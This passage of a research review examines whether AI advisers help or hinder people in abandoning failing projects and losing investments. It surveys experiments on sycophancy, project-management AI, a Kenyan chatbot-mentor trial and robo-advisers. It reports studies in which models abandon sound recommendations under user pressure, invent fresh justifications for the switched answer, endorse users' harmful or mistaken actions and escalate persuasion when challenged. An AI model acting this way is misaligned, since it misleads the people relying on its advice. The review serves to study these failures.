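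In one experiment, the request mentioned a price someone else had suggested. Both models moved towards plausible suggestions and gave less weight to absurd ones. A suggestion of $52 lowered Claude's average price by about $3 when it came from an intern and by about $8 when it came from the consulting firm McKinsey. A consultant's opinion is some evidence about the right price, so this isn't necessarily sycophancy.

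In another experiment, the model first recommended a price. The user then asked whether it was sure and reported a price that someone else had suggested. If the model didn't adopt that price, the user repeated it up to four more times, more assertively each time. The table shows how often the models ended up recommending exactly the suggested price.

| Suggested price | Claude, after one challenge | Claude, after up to five | GPT, after one challenge | GPT, after up to five |
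|---|---|---|---|---|
| $78 (Claude) or $70 (GPT) | 97.5% | 100% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| $100 (Claude) or $90 (GPT) | 63.6% | 99.3% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| $160 | 12.6% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| $10 | 0% | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures may understate how far GPT moved, because in the first experiment it often settled near a suggested price without matching it. Still, the difference between the models is very large. Claude gave in to most of the high prices and held out only against the price below cost. (Neither model ever accepted $1,000.)

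Claude also changed its reasons when it changed its answer. In one conversation, it recommended a price of $48 for a shirt, then was told that an intern had suggested $160. It switched to $160 and explained that the shirt's quality placed it among luxury brands, although nothing about the shirt had changed. A manager who saw only the second answer would have thought it was an independent analysis.

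The same thing could happen to advice about a failing project. If a chatbot tells the café owner to close and she replies, "Are you sure? My business partner thinks we should finish", it might reverse its advice and supply fluent reasons for finishing. This is an inference, because the prices came from third parties and the user had no stake in them. Cohen and Hage-Youssef therefore measured how easily models give way, not how they respond to signs that a user has invested in something. If a model gives way this easily, a user who is tired of a project could also talk it out of correct advice to continue.

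### What endorsement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms users' actions and self-image as well as their factual claims. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, on three kinds of message:

- Requests for everyday advice. People endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 points higher.
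- Posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. The researchers used only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models endorsed 51% of them.
- Descriptions of harmful, dishonest or illegal actions. The models endorsed 47%.

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results by saying that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. That figure matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it appears to be a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. The rates for everyday advice also exclude replies that neither endorsed nor rejected what the user did. The median model took a clear side in only 885 of about 3,000 replies. The rates could therefore leave out replies that accepted the user's framing without judging the plan.

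The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how endorsement affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people who got endorsement rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than those who got disapproval. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict. In letters to the other person, 50% of people who got endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got disapproval.

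Refusing to apologise, like escalation, lets people avoid admitting a mistake. Staw's participants put more money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves, and a chatbot that told them they had chosen well might have led them to put in even more. This is only an analogy, because nobody in the apology experiments had a project to abandon.

The comparison also had no neutral group, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Everyone received either endorsement or disapproval, so the results can't show whether endorsement made people more stubborn than they would have been without a chatbot, or whether disapproval made them less so.

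Conlon and Schwardmann did include people who had no chatbot. Their standard chatbot flattered people but still moved their choices away from their initial leanings. Even the version told to be more supportive didn't push people significantly further towards those leanings than no chatbot did. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed (82%) had expected the standard chatbot to drive people with opposite leanings further apart. However, these leanings were only minutes old, unlike an owner's commitment to her business.

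The two teams also disagree about whether companies have a reason to make chatbots more flattering. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-supportive version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. People may like agreement only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic.

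Flattery could still matter by changing whom people ask for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,364 people to three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. People normally preferred advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The workshop owner might be less likely to consult the friend who has watched him lose money for years if his chatbot flatters him.

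### Encouragement for desperate users

*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing how models respond when users show how much they have invested. Its simulated users wanted to quit an office job and write full time, expand an online shop with a loan, or emigrate. The plans were all weak. The writer, for example, had about 500 followers, earned about $75 a month from essays and had six months of savings.

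Some users gave all the facts in one message, and others spread them over several. A third group also spread them out, but expressed distress as well, with lines such as "I can only breathe when I write". Every user then announced their decision, asked whether it was a good choice and demanded reassurance.

Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 on how strongly they endorsed the plan. The average was 12.2 for a single message, 18.6 for several messages without emotion and 31.5 for several messages with emotion. The difference between the first two averages could be chance, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain the effect of emotion.

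| Model | Several messages, no emotion | Several messages, with emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 |

The rise was statistically significant for every model except Claude Opus 4.8, which showed a small fall that could be due to chance. Each figure is based on only 18 conversations. Scores from a different judging model showed a similar pattern.

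The scores may exaggerate how much the advice changed, because they measure comfort as well as endorsement. They combine eight items worth up to four points each, including "supportive tone", encouragement, optimism, praise and several kinds of warning. If a model gave the same advice but changed its tone from least to most supportive, its score would rise by 4 out of 32, or 12.5 points out of 100, which is nearly as much as the average effect of 12.9 points. The actual rise probably came from several items, but we can't tell from the total alone how many users received worse advice.

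Burnout is a fact about the job, and it makes staying worse, although Shin and colleagues describe the facts as identical with and without emotion. So a model could reasonably be somewhat more sympathetic to leaving, but $75 a month still wouldn't be enough to live on.

These users also wanted to give up a secure job. Sycophancy favours whatever the user seems to want, so if models encouraged these users because the users were desperate to leave, it can lead people to quit too early as well as to escalate their commitment.

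### The missing experiment

To test whether signs of a user's investment affect a model's advice, a researcher would have to vary the amount or kind of investment and keep everything else the same. The sunk-cost experiments by Bose and by Imperatrice and colleagues varied past spending, but they asked a model to make the decision itself, so there was no user whose hopes it could try to satisfy. Barkett and colleagues also left out the user, because they gave the model an invested persona of its own.

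The guitar workshop could serve as a template. The owner would say he had spent nothing, £600, £6,000 or £60,000, or had worked on it for a month or ten years, or that it was his life's work. Every version would give the same remaining savings and say how much he would pay for the pleasure of another year, so the added sentence would give no information about the future.

The researcher would also vary the expected sales, so that staying open was clearly wrong in some versions, clearly right in others and a close decision in the rest. Judges would record separately whether the model comforted the user, accepted the user's framing, endorsed continuing and compared the options by their future prospects. The test should cover dozens of projects, not just the workshop.

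Varying what the owner says he wants would help to explain any effect of the sum invested. He would say in some versions that he hoped to stay open, in others that he hoped to close, and in the rest he would say nothing about it. If a larger sum made the model favour staying open only when he said nothing, the model would probably be using the sum to infer what he wanted. If it did so even when he said he hoped to close, the model would seem to be treating the past spending itself as a reason to stay open.

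### When models discourage too much

Developers who try to remove sycophancy could produce models that discourage people needlessly. Many tests can't detect this error. All the plans in Shin and colleagues' experiment were rash, and all the Reddit users in Cheng and colleagues' test had been judged to be in the wrong, so a model that disapproved of everything would get a perfect score on both. Claude Opus 4.8 may have judged the rash plans well, but the experiment can't show whether it would have supported a good one.

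Correcting the training has a similar problem. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a model agrees with a user's false belief. This works when the developer knows which beliefs are false, as with factual questions, but nobody knows in advance which hopeful café owners are right. If the developer penalised agreement with all of them, the model would learn to discourage the owner who expects to earn £25,000 along with the one who expects £9,000.

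A model can also become colder without giving worse advice. *ELEPHANT* counts emotional validation as a form of sycophancy, so training a model to do well on it might remove comfort as well as bad advice. To avoid this, *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate scores. In each of its 500 scenarios, a simulated user sends five messages and pressures the model. One score measures whether the model holds its position when the user merely insists but changes it when given new evidence. The other measures whether it acknowledges the user's feelings accurately and leaves personal decisions to them.

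The researchers tested eight widely used models, which either gave in to the user or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive. These results are among the latest measurements of sycophancy, but they don't show how often it happens in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke failures. They wrote two versions of each scenario and kept the one that another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had failed. A cold answer also isn't necessarily bad advice, since a model that dismissively tells the workshop owner to close may still be right.

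This coldness seems largely unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the chatbot's replies as well as their content, and a warmer tone made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. A chatbot could probably comfort the workshop owner without weakening its advice to close. But comfort may not make the advice more persuasive, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that flattery and validation made people more receptive to criticism.

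If people discount the flattery they expect, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, someone with a good project may also dismiss honest encouragement as politeness and give up too early.

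## Does AI help managers and founders stop failing projects?

No published study appears to have measured whether AI advice leads managers or founders to close projects they should close. Researchers have interviewed project managers who used AI, asked executives how they would respond to AI advice on new investments, and tracked the profits of small businesses whose owners could consult a chatbot. This indirect evidence suggests that AI advice can change what people do, but that its value depends heavily on who receives it and how they use it.

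### Forecasts, reviews and sounding boards

Some companies use machine learning to forecast delays and cost overruns. The software finds patterns in the records of past projects and flags current projects that resemble ones that ran late or over budget. In *Is AI All Smoke and Mirrors or Will It Transform Our Profession*, Dacre calls such forecasting perhaps the most anticipated use of AI in project management, but describes its benefits as promised but not yet demonstrated.

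Deciding whether to stop a project takes a good estimate of its benefits as well as an accurate forecast of its costs. Suppose a company has spent £3 million on new warehouse software and expects to finish it for another £1 million. A forecasting tool then puts the remaining cost at £2 million. The company should still finish the software if it will save £2.5 million, but not if it will save £1.5 million, which would have justified only the original estimate. A manager who accepts the higher cost could still decide that the savings will be higher too. In an experiment with 345 people involved in project decisions, Meyer (2014), in *The effect of optimism bias on the decision to terminate failing projects*, found that undue optimism about what a project would deliver significantly affected escalation.

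AI can also review the business case for a project. PDMA's *AI-PRISM* describes a model that predicts whether a new product will succeed by scoring it on seven factors. Managers originally did the scoring, but the developers then had AI score 13 projects, arguing that this would eliminate managers' biases. However, the AI worked from short descriptions of each product, its market and the company, so a hopeful description could reintroduce the bias. Even an accurate prediction may not show whether to continue, because a product that will never earn back its full development cost may still be worth finishing if it will earn more than the remaining cost. For now, such scores only inform managers' decisions. Stage-Gate, a consultancy, reports in *Predicting New Product Success with AI* that a 2024 study found no American or European firm that had handed investment decisions about new products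 to AI, or planned to.

The most informal way for a manager or founder to use AI is to describe a project to a chatbot and ask for its opinion. In the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers judgement unless used carefully*, the researcher Dirk Lindebaum argues that managers who are short of time may then stop asking questions and seeking other perspectives. He offers no measurement of this effect, but it could matter a great deal for a failing project. Kerzner and Zeitoun (2026) write in *Early Warning Signs* that project teams generally notice problems before these show up on dashboards and in reports. A manager who consults the chatbot instead of the team may therefore not hear about problems the team has already noticed.

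### Managers who wait and managers who override

A warning helps only if someone acts on it. Kerzner and Zeitoun describe leaders who refuse to hear about early signs of trouble or don't trust the data. This problem is older than AI forecasting. Haji-Kazemi, Andersen and Klakegg surveyed Norwegian project managers about it for *Barriers against effective responses to early warning signs in projects* (2015).

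For the University of Southampton doctoral thesis *Understanding project managers' behaviour when using artificial intelligence for project control*, Kockum (2025) interviewed 22 project managers who had used AI to check projects against their plans. Kockum proposes two patterns of behaviour, a "wait effect" to explain why managers who use AI escalate their commitment and an "override AI bias" to explain why they de-escalate.

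The names suggest how each might work. A manager who sees a warning may wait for the next report before acting, while the project continues to use up money. If the warehouse project costs £100,000 a week, waiting four weeks costs £400,000. Another manager may overrule the system and cut back on her own judgment. If this reading is right, the result casts doubt on the idea that AI will get managers to stop failing projects, because they cut back when they went against it.

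Kockum suggests that more trust in AI could reduce these biases. That would help when the AI is right, but when it is wrong, the manager who overrides it may be the only person preventing a mistake. In Shaw and Nave's study, people solving puzzles readily adopted an AI's wrong answers.

One consultant in the transcripts, published as *Interview data*, had used a scheduling tool that flagged tasks at risk of running late but couldn't suggest a remedy. The team had to find one itself, which was usually difficult. A manager in that position may wait because she doesn't know what else to do, not because of what the company has already spent.

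Another interviewee, a project controller, said that the AI in his planning software "assures us that everything is okay until it notifies me that something isn't". He added that it wasn't always right. Managers who take the lack of a warning as reassurance may fail to act on problems the AI doesn't flag.

Kockum also lists factors that influence the two patterns, including whether the AI explains its output and how unique the project is. A manager who considers her project unique can easily justify dismissing a forecast based on other projects. The consultant thought people in the profession give too much weight to differences between projects.

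FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* describes an experiment in which employees were more reluctant to use an algorithm's advice in decisions about people than in decisions about objects. Explaining the algorithm reduced this reluctance for decisions about people but made no difference for those about objects. People often lose their roles when a project closes, so explanations might help there, though the researchers didn't test closures.

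Interviews like Kockum's can show what managers notice and how they explain their choices, but not how common a pattern is or whether the same managers would have stopped sooner without AI. They are especially weak evidence on escalation, because people who are escalating may not recognise it. The consultant admitted to being "in denial" when influenced by sunk costs, but couldn't recall a clear example.

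The word "escalation" is also a problem. The consultant used it for a project that needs extra attention, as when a conflict escalates. The interviewer then asked how the consultant reacted to "project escalation", which could mean a project in difficulty rather than continued funding of a failing one. If other interviewees understood the word the same way, some of the apparent evidence about escalation of commitment may be about ordinary troubleshooting.

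Kockum (2025), in *Dataset for thesis*, dates the data collection to January 2020 through July 2024. Both of these interviews took place in early 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT was released, so they concern scheduling software, not chatbots.

### Experiments on managers' decisions

Random assignment could show whether an AI adviser causes managers to stop failing projects. Marx and colleagues designed such an experiment for ICIS 2021, an information systems conference. Participants would make decisions about a fictional digital innovation project, and the researchers would test whether an AI decision aid reduced escalation, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project. They also planned to test whether any effect came from people relying on the aid, and whether the effect varied with personality and familiarity with AI.

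The experiment seems to have no published results. Benjamin Ampel, one of the researchers, has a web page for the Marx and colleagues paper that lists only the proposal. Rønning's Stavanger trial of misleading AI advice has no results yet either.

Other experiments tested AI advice on new investments. In *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave 150 senior managers a written scenario about investing in research and development. They concluded that AI advice changes managers' choices and skews how they perceive the outcomes.

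In a second study, the two researchers gave executives the same choice of whether to invest in a new technology that an AI system had recommended. The executives said how likely they were to invest and how much they would commit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Same AI Advice Prompts Executives to Make Entirely Different Choices*. CIO Dive reports that the 140 American executives responded differently to the recommendation and reached different decisions.

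Nobody in these scenarios had to give up a failing project, and in the second study the AI's advice always favoured spending. A manager who overrelies on AI might follow good advice to stop as readily as advice to spend, or she might follow advice only when it lets her do what she already wanted. These experiments don't show which.

The more recent *Who's Steering Whom, and in which Direction* (Kögel, Meile and Canos Daros, 2025) compared 37 top managers' answers on project decisions with answers from AI and found systematic differences. Like the earlier work, it doesn't show whose answers were better.

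*Beyond Black Boxes* reports a much larger randomised experiment with 976 managers. Some had no AI, some had a general assistant, and others used Aristotle, a system of several AI agents built for strategic decisions. The experiment examined how managers reasoned and which strategies they chose, but not whether they ended projects. Barkett and colleagues' pairs of models often escalated, so using more agents wouldn't necessarily make stopping easier.

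AI might help most by improving the forecasts that managers and founders use to decide whether to stop a project. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) rewarded more than 6,000 American firms for predicting their own sales accurately. The forecasts were still poor, with predictable errors and overconfidence, particularly at smaller firms.

But language models make similar errors. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that models' forecasts of stock returns extended recent trends too far, were too optimistic on average and had ranges that were too narrow. If a model did the same with a product's sales, it might forecast failure for a sound product after one bad month, or recovery for a failing one after a lucky month. The comparison is loose, because individual stock returns tend to reverse, while a product's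 decline may well continue.

### Kenyan businesses with an AI mentor

The best evidence on how AI advice affects real businesses comes from Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as poultry farms, fast-food stalls and computer shops. In 2023, they gave 322 owners, chosen at random, free access to an adviser built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp. The other 318 received a business training guide, which almost none of them used. The researchers surveyed all the owners about their revenue and profit three times before the adviser became available and four times afterwards.

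On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners who had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those above the median may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the gain. After Otis and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran, only the result for weaker businesses was statistically significant (p = 0.02, compared with p = 0.09 for stronger ones).

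Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the researchers attribute the split to which suggestions the owners chose. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that weaker owners tended to follow generic advice to cut prices and advertise, while stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One cybercafé owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

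Generic advice can do damage quickly. Suppose a shop buys an item for 40 shillings and sells 100 a month at 50 shillings each, for a profit of 1,000 shillings. If the owner cuts the price to 45 on such advice, she must sell 200 a month to earn the same profit.

In the trial's data, 36% of the owners reported using ChatGPT at least once a week before the experiment, which contradicts the same article's statement that 80% had never used ChatGPT or a similar tool. Prior use doesn't seem to explain the split, because the adviser's effect didn't differ detectably between frequent users and the rest.

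The trial's implications for failing businesses are less clear. The weaker owners were below the median, but that doesn't mean they should have closed. The researchers also combined revenue and profit into a single index, so a sensible closure could count as a poor result. If an owner closed a shop that took 30,000 shillings a month but lost 5,000, her profit would improve by 5,000 while her revenue fell by 30,000.

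The adviser's design may also have steered owners away from closing, because the researchers instructed it to answer every question with three to five practical suggestions. One owner of a motorcycle spares shop wrote that customers were drifting away and asked how to bring them back. A list of ways to do that would accept the owner's assumption that the shop will stay open. Owners received nearly two dozen suggestions on average, so even if one had been to consider closing, a struggling owner could easily have chosen another. GPT-4 is now an old model, but owners would still choose which suggestions to follow from a better one.

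### An adviser with no career at stake

AI might help because it has no job, bonus or reputation that depends on the project. Staw's experiment suggested that people who are responsible for a failing investment have a reason to defend it. Kockum's consultant said that managers avoid exposing problems because they fear that someone will stop the project and their careers will suffer. In Barkett and colleagues' experiment, o4-mini readily cut funding to a failing division when it invested alone, but not when it played an executive with a personal stake in one.

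This argument shows that the adviser lacks one motive to continue, but the manager still has it and often decides what the adviser is told. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) includes strategic misrepresentation in its list of biases, which means deliberately distorting information to get a project approved or keep it going.

Suppose a project needs another £2 million and will probably bring in £1.5 million, but the manager tells a chatbot to expect £2.5 million. The chatbot can correctly compare the remaining cost with the expected revenue and still recommend finishing the project. The directors then read what looks like an independent analysis, although the recommendation depends on the manager's figure. She could get the same result without lying, by leaving out that a major customer has withdrawn.

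A manager can also keep asking until she gets the answer she wants. If a chatbot recommends finishing the project in one reply out of five, and each reply is independent of the others, five attempts give her about a 67% chance of at least one favourable reply (1 − 0.8⁵). Or she can simply ask for a persuasive case for continuing. A sceptical finance director could just as easily ask for the case against, but the manager usually knows more about the project and can choose which facts to share.

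Directors who question the chatbot's analysis may learn little from its reply about whether the analysis was sound. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers to a business problem. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely GPT-4 defended its answers. In Cohen and Hage-Youssef's pricing experiment, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave in when challenged.

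Managers can mislead human consultants too, but a consultant can call the customer and risks their reputation by signing a bad report. A chatbot that sees only the manager's summary has neither safeguard. The case for AI as an independent adviser is therefore stronger when the system takes its figures directly from invoices and timesheets and reports to the directors as well as the manager. Even then, somebody has to record honestly how much of the work is done.

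AI could also affect how responsible managers feel for a project. Fortune (2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group study in which nearly a third of managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union described AI as a teammate or employee. A manager who started a project on an AI's recommendation might find it easier to abandon, as Staw and Fox's students gave less to a failing division when they had inherited the decision. She might instead cite the recommendation as a reason to continue. No experiment appears to have tested which is more common.

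## Do automated advisers help investors sell losing holdings?

Many investors put off selling losing shares, even though a sale takes only seconds. Automated advisers seem to help a little. A portfolio tool at an Indian brokerage and an experimental adviser in a German laboratory both reduced the disposition effect, the tendency to sell holdings that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Only the German experiment shows that people sold more of their losing holdings.

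This is direct evidence about automated advice, because investors decided what to sell with money at stake. But it is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because both tools followed fixed rules. Researchers have studied how language models trade and what they tell people to buy, but apparently not whether the models help people sell at a loss.

### Measuring the disposition effect

Shefrin and Statman identified the effect in 1985, and Odean later proposed the usual measure, according to *Corporate transparency and the disposition effect* (2026):

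disposition effect = share of gains realised − share of losses realised

An investor realises a gain or loss by selling. Suppose she owns shares in 14 companies, four worth more than she paid and ten worth less, and sells two of each. She has realised 2/4 (50%) of her gains but only 2/10 (20%) of her losses, so her disposition effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The measure runs from −1, for someone who sells every losing holding and keeps every winner, to 1, for someone who does the opposite.

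Say she paid £1,000 for one of the losing holdings and could now sell it for £600. The £400 she has lost is a sunk cost, but she can still recover the £600. Leaving aside taxes and fees, she should keep the shares only if she would be willing to buy them today for £600. The disposition effect resembles the sunk-cost effect because a past payment influences a choice that should depend on the future. Responsibility may matter too, as it did in Staw's experiment. *Corporate transparency and the disposition effect* describes research in which risk-takers who had a choice held losing positions longer than those who had none.

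Keeping a share requires no further spending. An investor who buys more as the price falls is more like Staw's students, or a gambler chasing losses, than one who only holds the share. The measure also counts selling winners too soon, which can be a form of premature exit. An adviser could therefore lower it by persuading people to keep their winners, without getting anyone to sell a losing share.

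The disposition effect may also come from bad forecasts. In *Irrational Beliefs May Drive the Disposition Effect*, Qiu, van de Kuilen and colleagues found the effect in 34% of 237 finance professionals and traced it mainly to errors in judging probabilities. A better forecast would help an investor who wrongly expects a fallen share to recover more than a reminder about sunk costs would.

### A tool that prepares the trades

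D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied clients of an Indian brokerage that introduced a free "portfolio optimizer" in July 2015. The tool loaded a client's shares and used three years of daily prices to calculate which mix had the best expected return for its risk. The mix could also include up to 15 other stocks. The tool then listed the necessary trades, which the client could place with one click.

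Before clients first used the tool, the share of gains they realised was about 2 percentage points higher than the share of losses. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.6 points (30%) smaller. The gap looks small partly because the researchers counted every day, including days when a client sold nothing.

People choose when to try such a tool, so something else might have changed their trading at the same time. To address this, the researchers looked at days when the brokerage's staff phoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who didn't pick up, and the disposition effect again fell more among the users. This is a better comparison, but the groups weren't chosen at random, because all the users had agreed to try the tool, while some of the clients who missed the call would have declined.

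It is also unclear whether clients sold more of their losing shares, because D'Acunto and colleagues report only the gap between gains and losses. Another of their results suggests that clients may mainly have kept more of their winners. Clients had been more likely to sell their best-performing stocks than their middling ones, and this difference shrank by 5.7 points. The difference between their worst-performing and middling stocks did not change detectably.

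The disposition effect fell for about 60% of the clients who had shown it most mildly before using the tool and almost 85% of those who had shown it most strongly. Some of these declines would have happened without the tool, because people with an unusually high score in one period tend to score lower in the next. The effect also fell more often among clients with five stocks or fewer. Clients with few stocks earned better returns after using the tool, whereas those with more than ten traded more but did not earn better returns.

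Part of the fall in the disposition effect may come from the tool's own trades, which the measure includes. The researchers think the tool favoured stocks that had risen strongly in previous years. Selling fallen stocks to buy these would lower the disposition effect even if the client learned nothing. The median client used the tool only once, which suggests that clients' own later decisions may have changed too. But one click could sell several losing stocks, and the data covered too short a period to show whether clients were learning.

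### An adviser that leaves the selling to the investor

Back, Morana and Spann (2023), in *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, tested advice that people had to carry out themselves. The 195 participants traded six imaginary assets in December 2019, and their earnings depended on the results. In each round, each asset's price rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each asset had a fixed chance of rising, between 40% and 60%, but participants didn't know which asset had which chance. An asset that had risen a lot probably had a higher chance of rising, so the best strategy was to hold the asset with the highest price.

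Half the participants could ask for advice from "Charles", a scripted chatbot that was not a language model. Charles always recommended buying the highest-priced asset and selling any cheaper ones, regardless of what the participant had paid for them.

Participants with access to Charles took 23% of their opportunities to sell at a loss, compared with 14% in the control group. They took 16% of their opportunities to sell at a gain, compared with 20%, a difference that could be due to chance. The average disposition effect was −0.07 with Charles and 0.06 without. Participants with Charles made an average profit of 137 units on their initial 2,000, compared with 60 in the control group.

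This is the clearest evidence that automated advice can help people sell at a loss when selling is right. But the best strategy would have produced an average disposition effect of −0.45, so access to Charles moved people only about a quarter of the way there. Of the 96 people who had access, 20 never asked for advice. Charles's rule favoured keeping the highest-priced asset even when the participant had bought it for more and so held it at a loss. The averages don't separate these cases, so they don't show how well people followed advice to keep a losing holding when that was right.

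In June 2021, Back and colleagues ran a second experiment with 407 people, all of whom had an adviser. For some, the adviser had a name (Charles), a picture and a chat window. Others got the same advice from a plain "Recommendation" button. The researchers also varied whether people had to ask for advice or received it automatically in every round.

| Adviser | Advice given | Average advice requests | Disposition effect | Final portfolio |
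|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | On request | 3.1 | −0.05 | 2,118 |
| Plain button | On request | 5.5 | −0.11 | 2,097 |
| Human-like | Automatically | 10.8 | −0.13 | 2,126 |
| Plain button | Automatically | 10.8 | −0.11 | 2,143 |

(For automatic advice, the requests column includes the recommendations that appeared without a request.)

People who had to type a request to Charles, the human-like adviser, asked for advice less often than people who could click a button, and 29.5% of them never asked, compared with 12.5% of those with the button. Back and colleagues suggest that asking something human-like for help threatens people's sense of independence. Typing a request also takes more effort than clicking a button, although people with Charles sent almost as many messages in total, counting small talk and other questions.

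The evidence that the human-like design affected selling is much weaker. A rough calculation suggests chance could easily explain the difference between −0.05 and −0.11. The people with the human-like adviser finished with slightly more money.

Clients using the Indian tool could approve a whole list of trades without facing each loss separately, whereas Charles's users had to decide on every sale. Back and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which automatic selling also reduced the disposition effect. Software that sells automatically doesn't have to overcome an investor's reluctance, but it will carry out bad sales as well as good ones.

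Reluctance to sell may also keep investors from following advice about what to buy. *Mired in Losses* (Barber, Chu and colleagues, 2026) links the disposition effect to investors buying fewer recommended stocks. An investor with little cash might have to sell a losing share to buy a recommended one.

### How language models trade

Language models may copy human investors rather than ignore the purchase price as Charles did. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had 14 models trade a single stock in simulated markets, and they conclude that the models show a strong disposition effect. The models were more likely to sell when the price was above the average they had paid, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' price forecasts.

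However, the stock's dividends made it worth 14 units throughout, and the researchers also used 14 as the purchase price of the shares each model started with. A gain on those shares therefore meant the stock was overpriced, so selling was sensible. Adjusting for forecasts doesn't solve this problem, because a trader who expects a price of 15 should be keener to sell at 18 than at 12, whatever she paid.

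*Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in GPT-4o and two smaller models, which mostly sold above their purchase price and bought below it. Here too, the models may have sold simply because the price was high.

By contrast, *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) found almost no disposition effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But its baseline prompt described an analytical investor who decides by expected values, which comes close to telling the model to ignore the purchase price. Ordinary users are unlikely to prompt a model that way. All four models are also old now.

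### What chatbots tell investors

In a 2026 survey cited by Greubel and colleagues, 54% of 836 British retail investors said they had used AI to get investment information.

In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) tested whether chatbots' advice reproduces investors' biases. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini 270 times how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk. The models put over 93% of the money they allocated to shares into American companies, compared with 59% in a global index fund. They also put as much as 28% into the three most heavily traded stocks, compared with 9% in the fund. The researchers later found similar biases in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

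Adding a sentence that told ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes, such as poor diversification, reduced the American share to about 80% and brought the share in heavily traded stocks close to the fund's level. Some of what the researchers counted as a risk may not have been bad advice. For example, Copilot put 46% of cautious investors' money into bond funds, which raised its score for concentration in one sector.

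These results are a reason to distrust chatbots' stock picks, but they are little evidence about whether chatbots help people cut losses, because the imaginary investors had only cash. *AI Financial Advice* (2026), which is more relevant, found that a language model tended to advise people on where to put new savings without telling them to adjust what they already owned, even when the researchers supplied the current portfolio. Someone who asks where to invest next month's savings might get a sensible answer and keep a bad holding because the chatbot never mentioned it.

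### From fixed rules to a conversation

*Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?*, a registered trial, tests ChatGPT in a version of Back and colleagues' trading game. The researchers planned to recruit 294 investors in September 2025. One group gets no AI, another can ask ChatGPT anything, and a third also gets ready-made prompts that explain the game and update ChatGPT after each round. The trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.137 between two groups. Charles's effect was 0.13, so the trial could miss a benefit of that size. The registry entry gives no results.

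No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model's advice on selling a losing holding changes when the prompt includes the purchase price. In a benchmark test by Malberg and colleagues, the model chooses between selling an asset that has recently risen and one that has recently fallen. But a model might sell the asset that rose because it expects the price to drop, not because of what the investor paid. A cleaner test would describe shares worth £600 in a tax-free account, keep the forecasts the same, and vary only the stated purchase price, using £300, £600, £1,000 or no price. The recommendation should be the same in all four versions. Outside such an account, the purchase price can affect tax, and an investor who can use a loss to reduce her tax bill has an extra reason to sell.

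The older studies show that people will sell at a loss when software advises it, and this is probably true of chatbots too. But the Indian tool loaded the client's holdings from the account, and nothing a participant typed could change Charles's recommendation. A chatbot may have only the information the user provides, and the user can leave out a losing share or ask, "My shares are down 40%. How long should I wait for them to recover?" If the chatbot replies with typical recovery times, it answers as though the user should wait.

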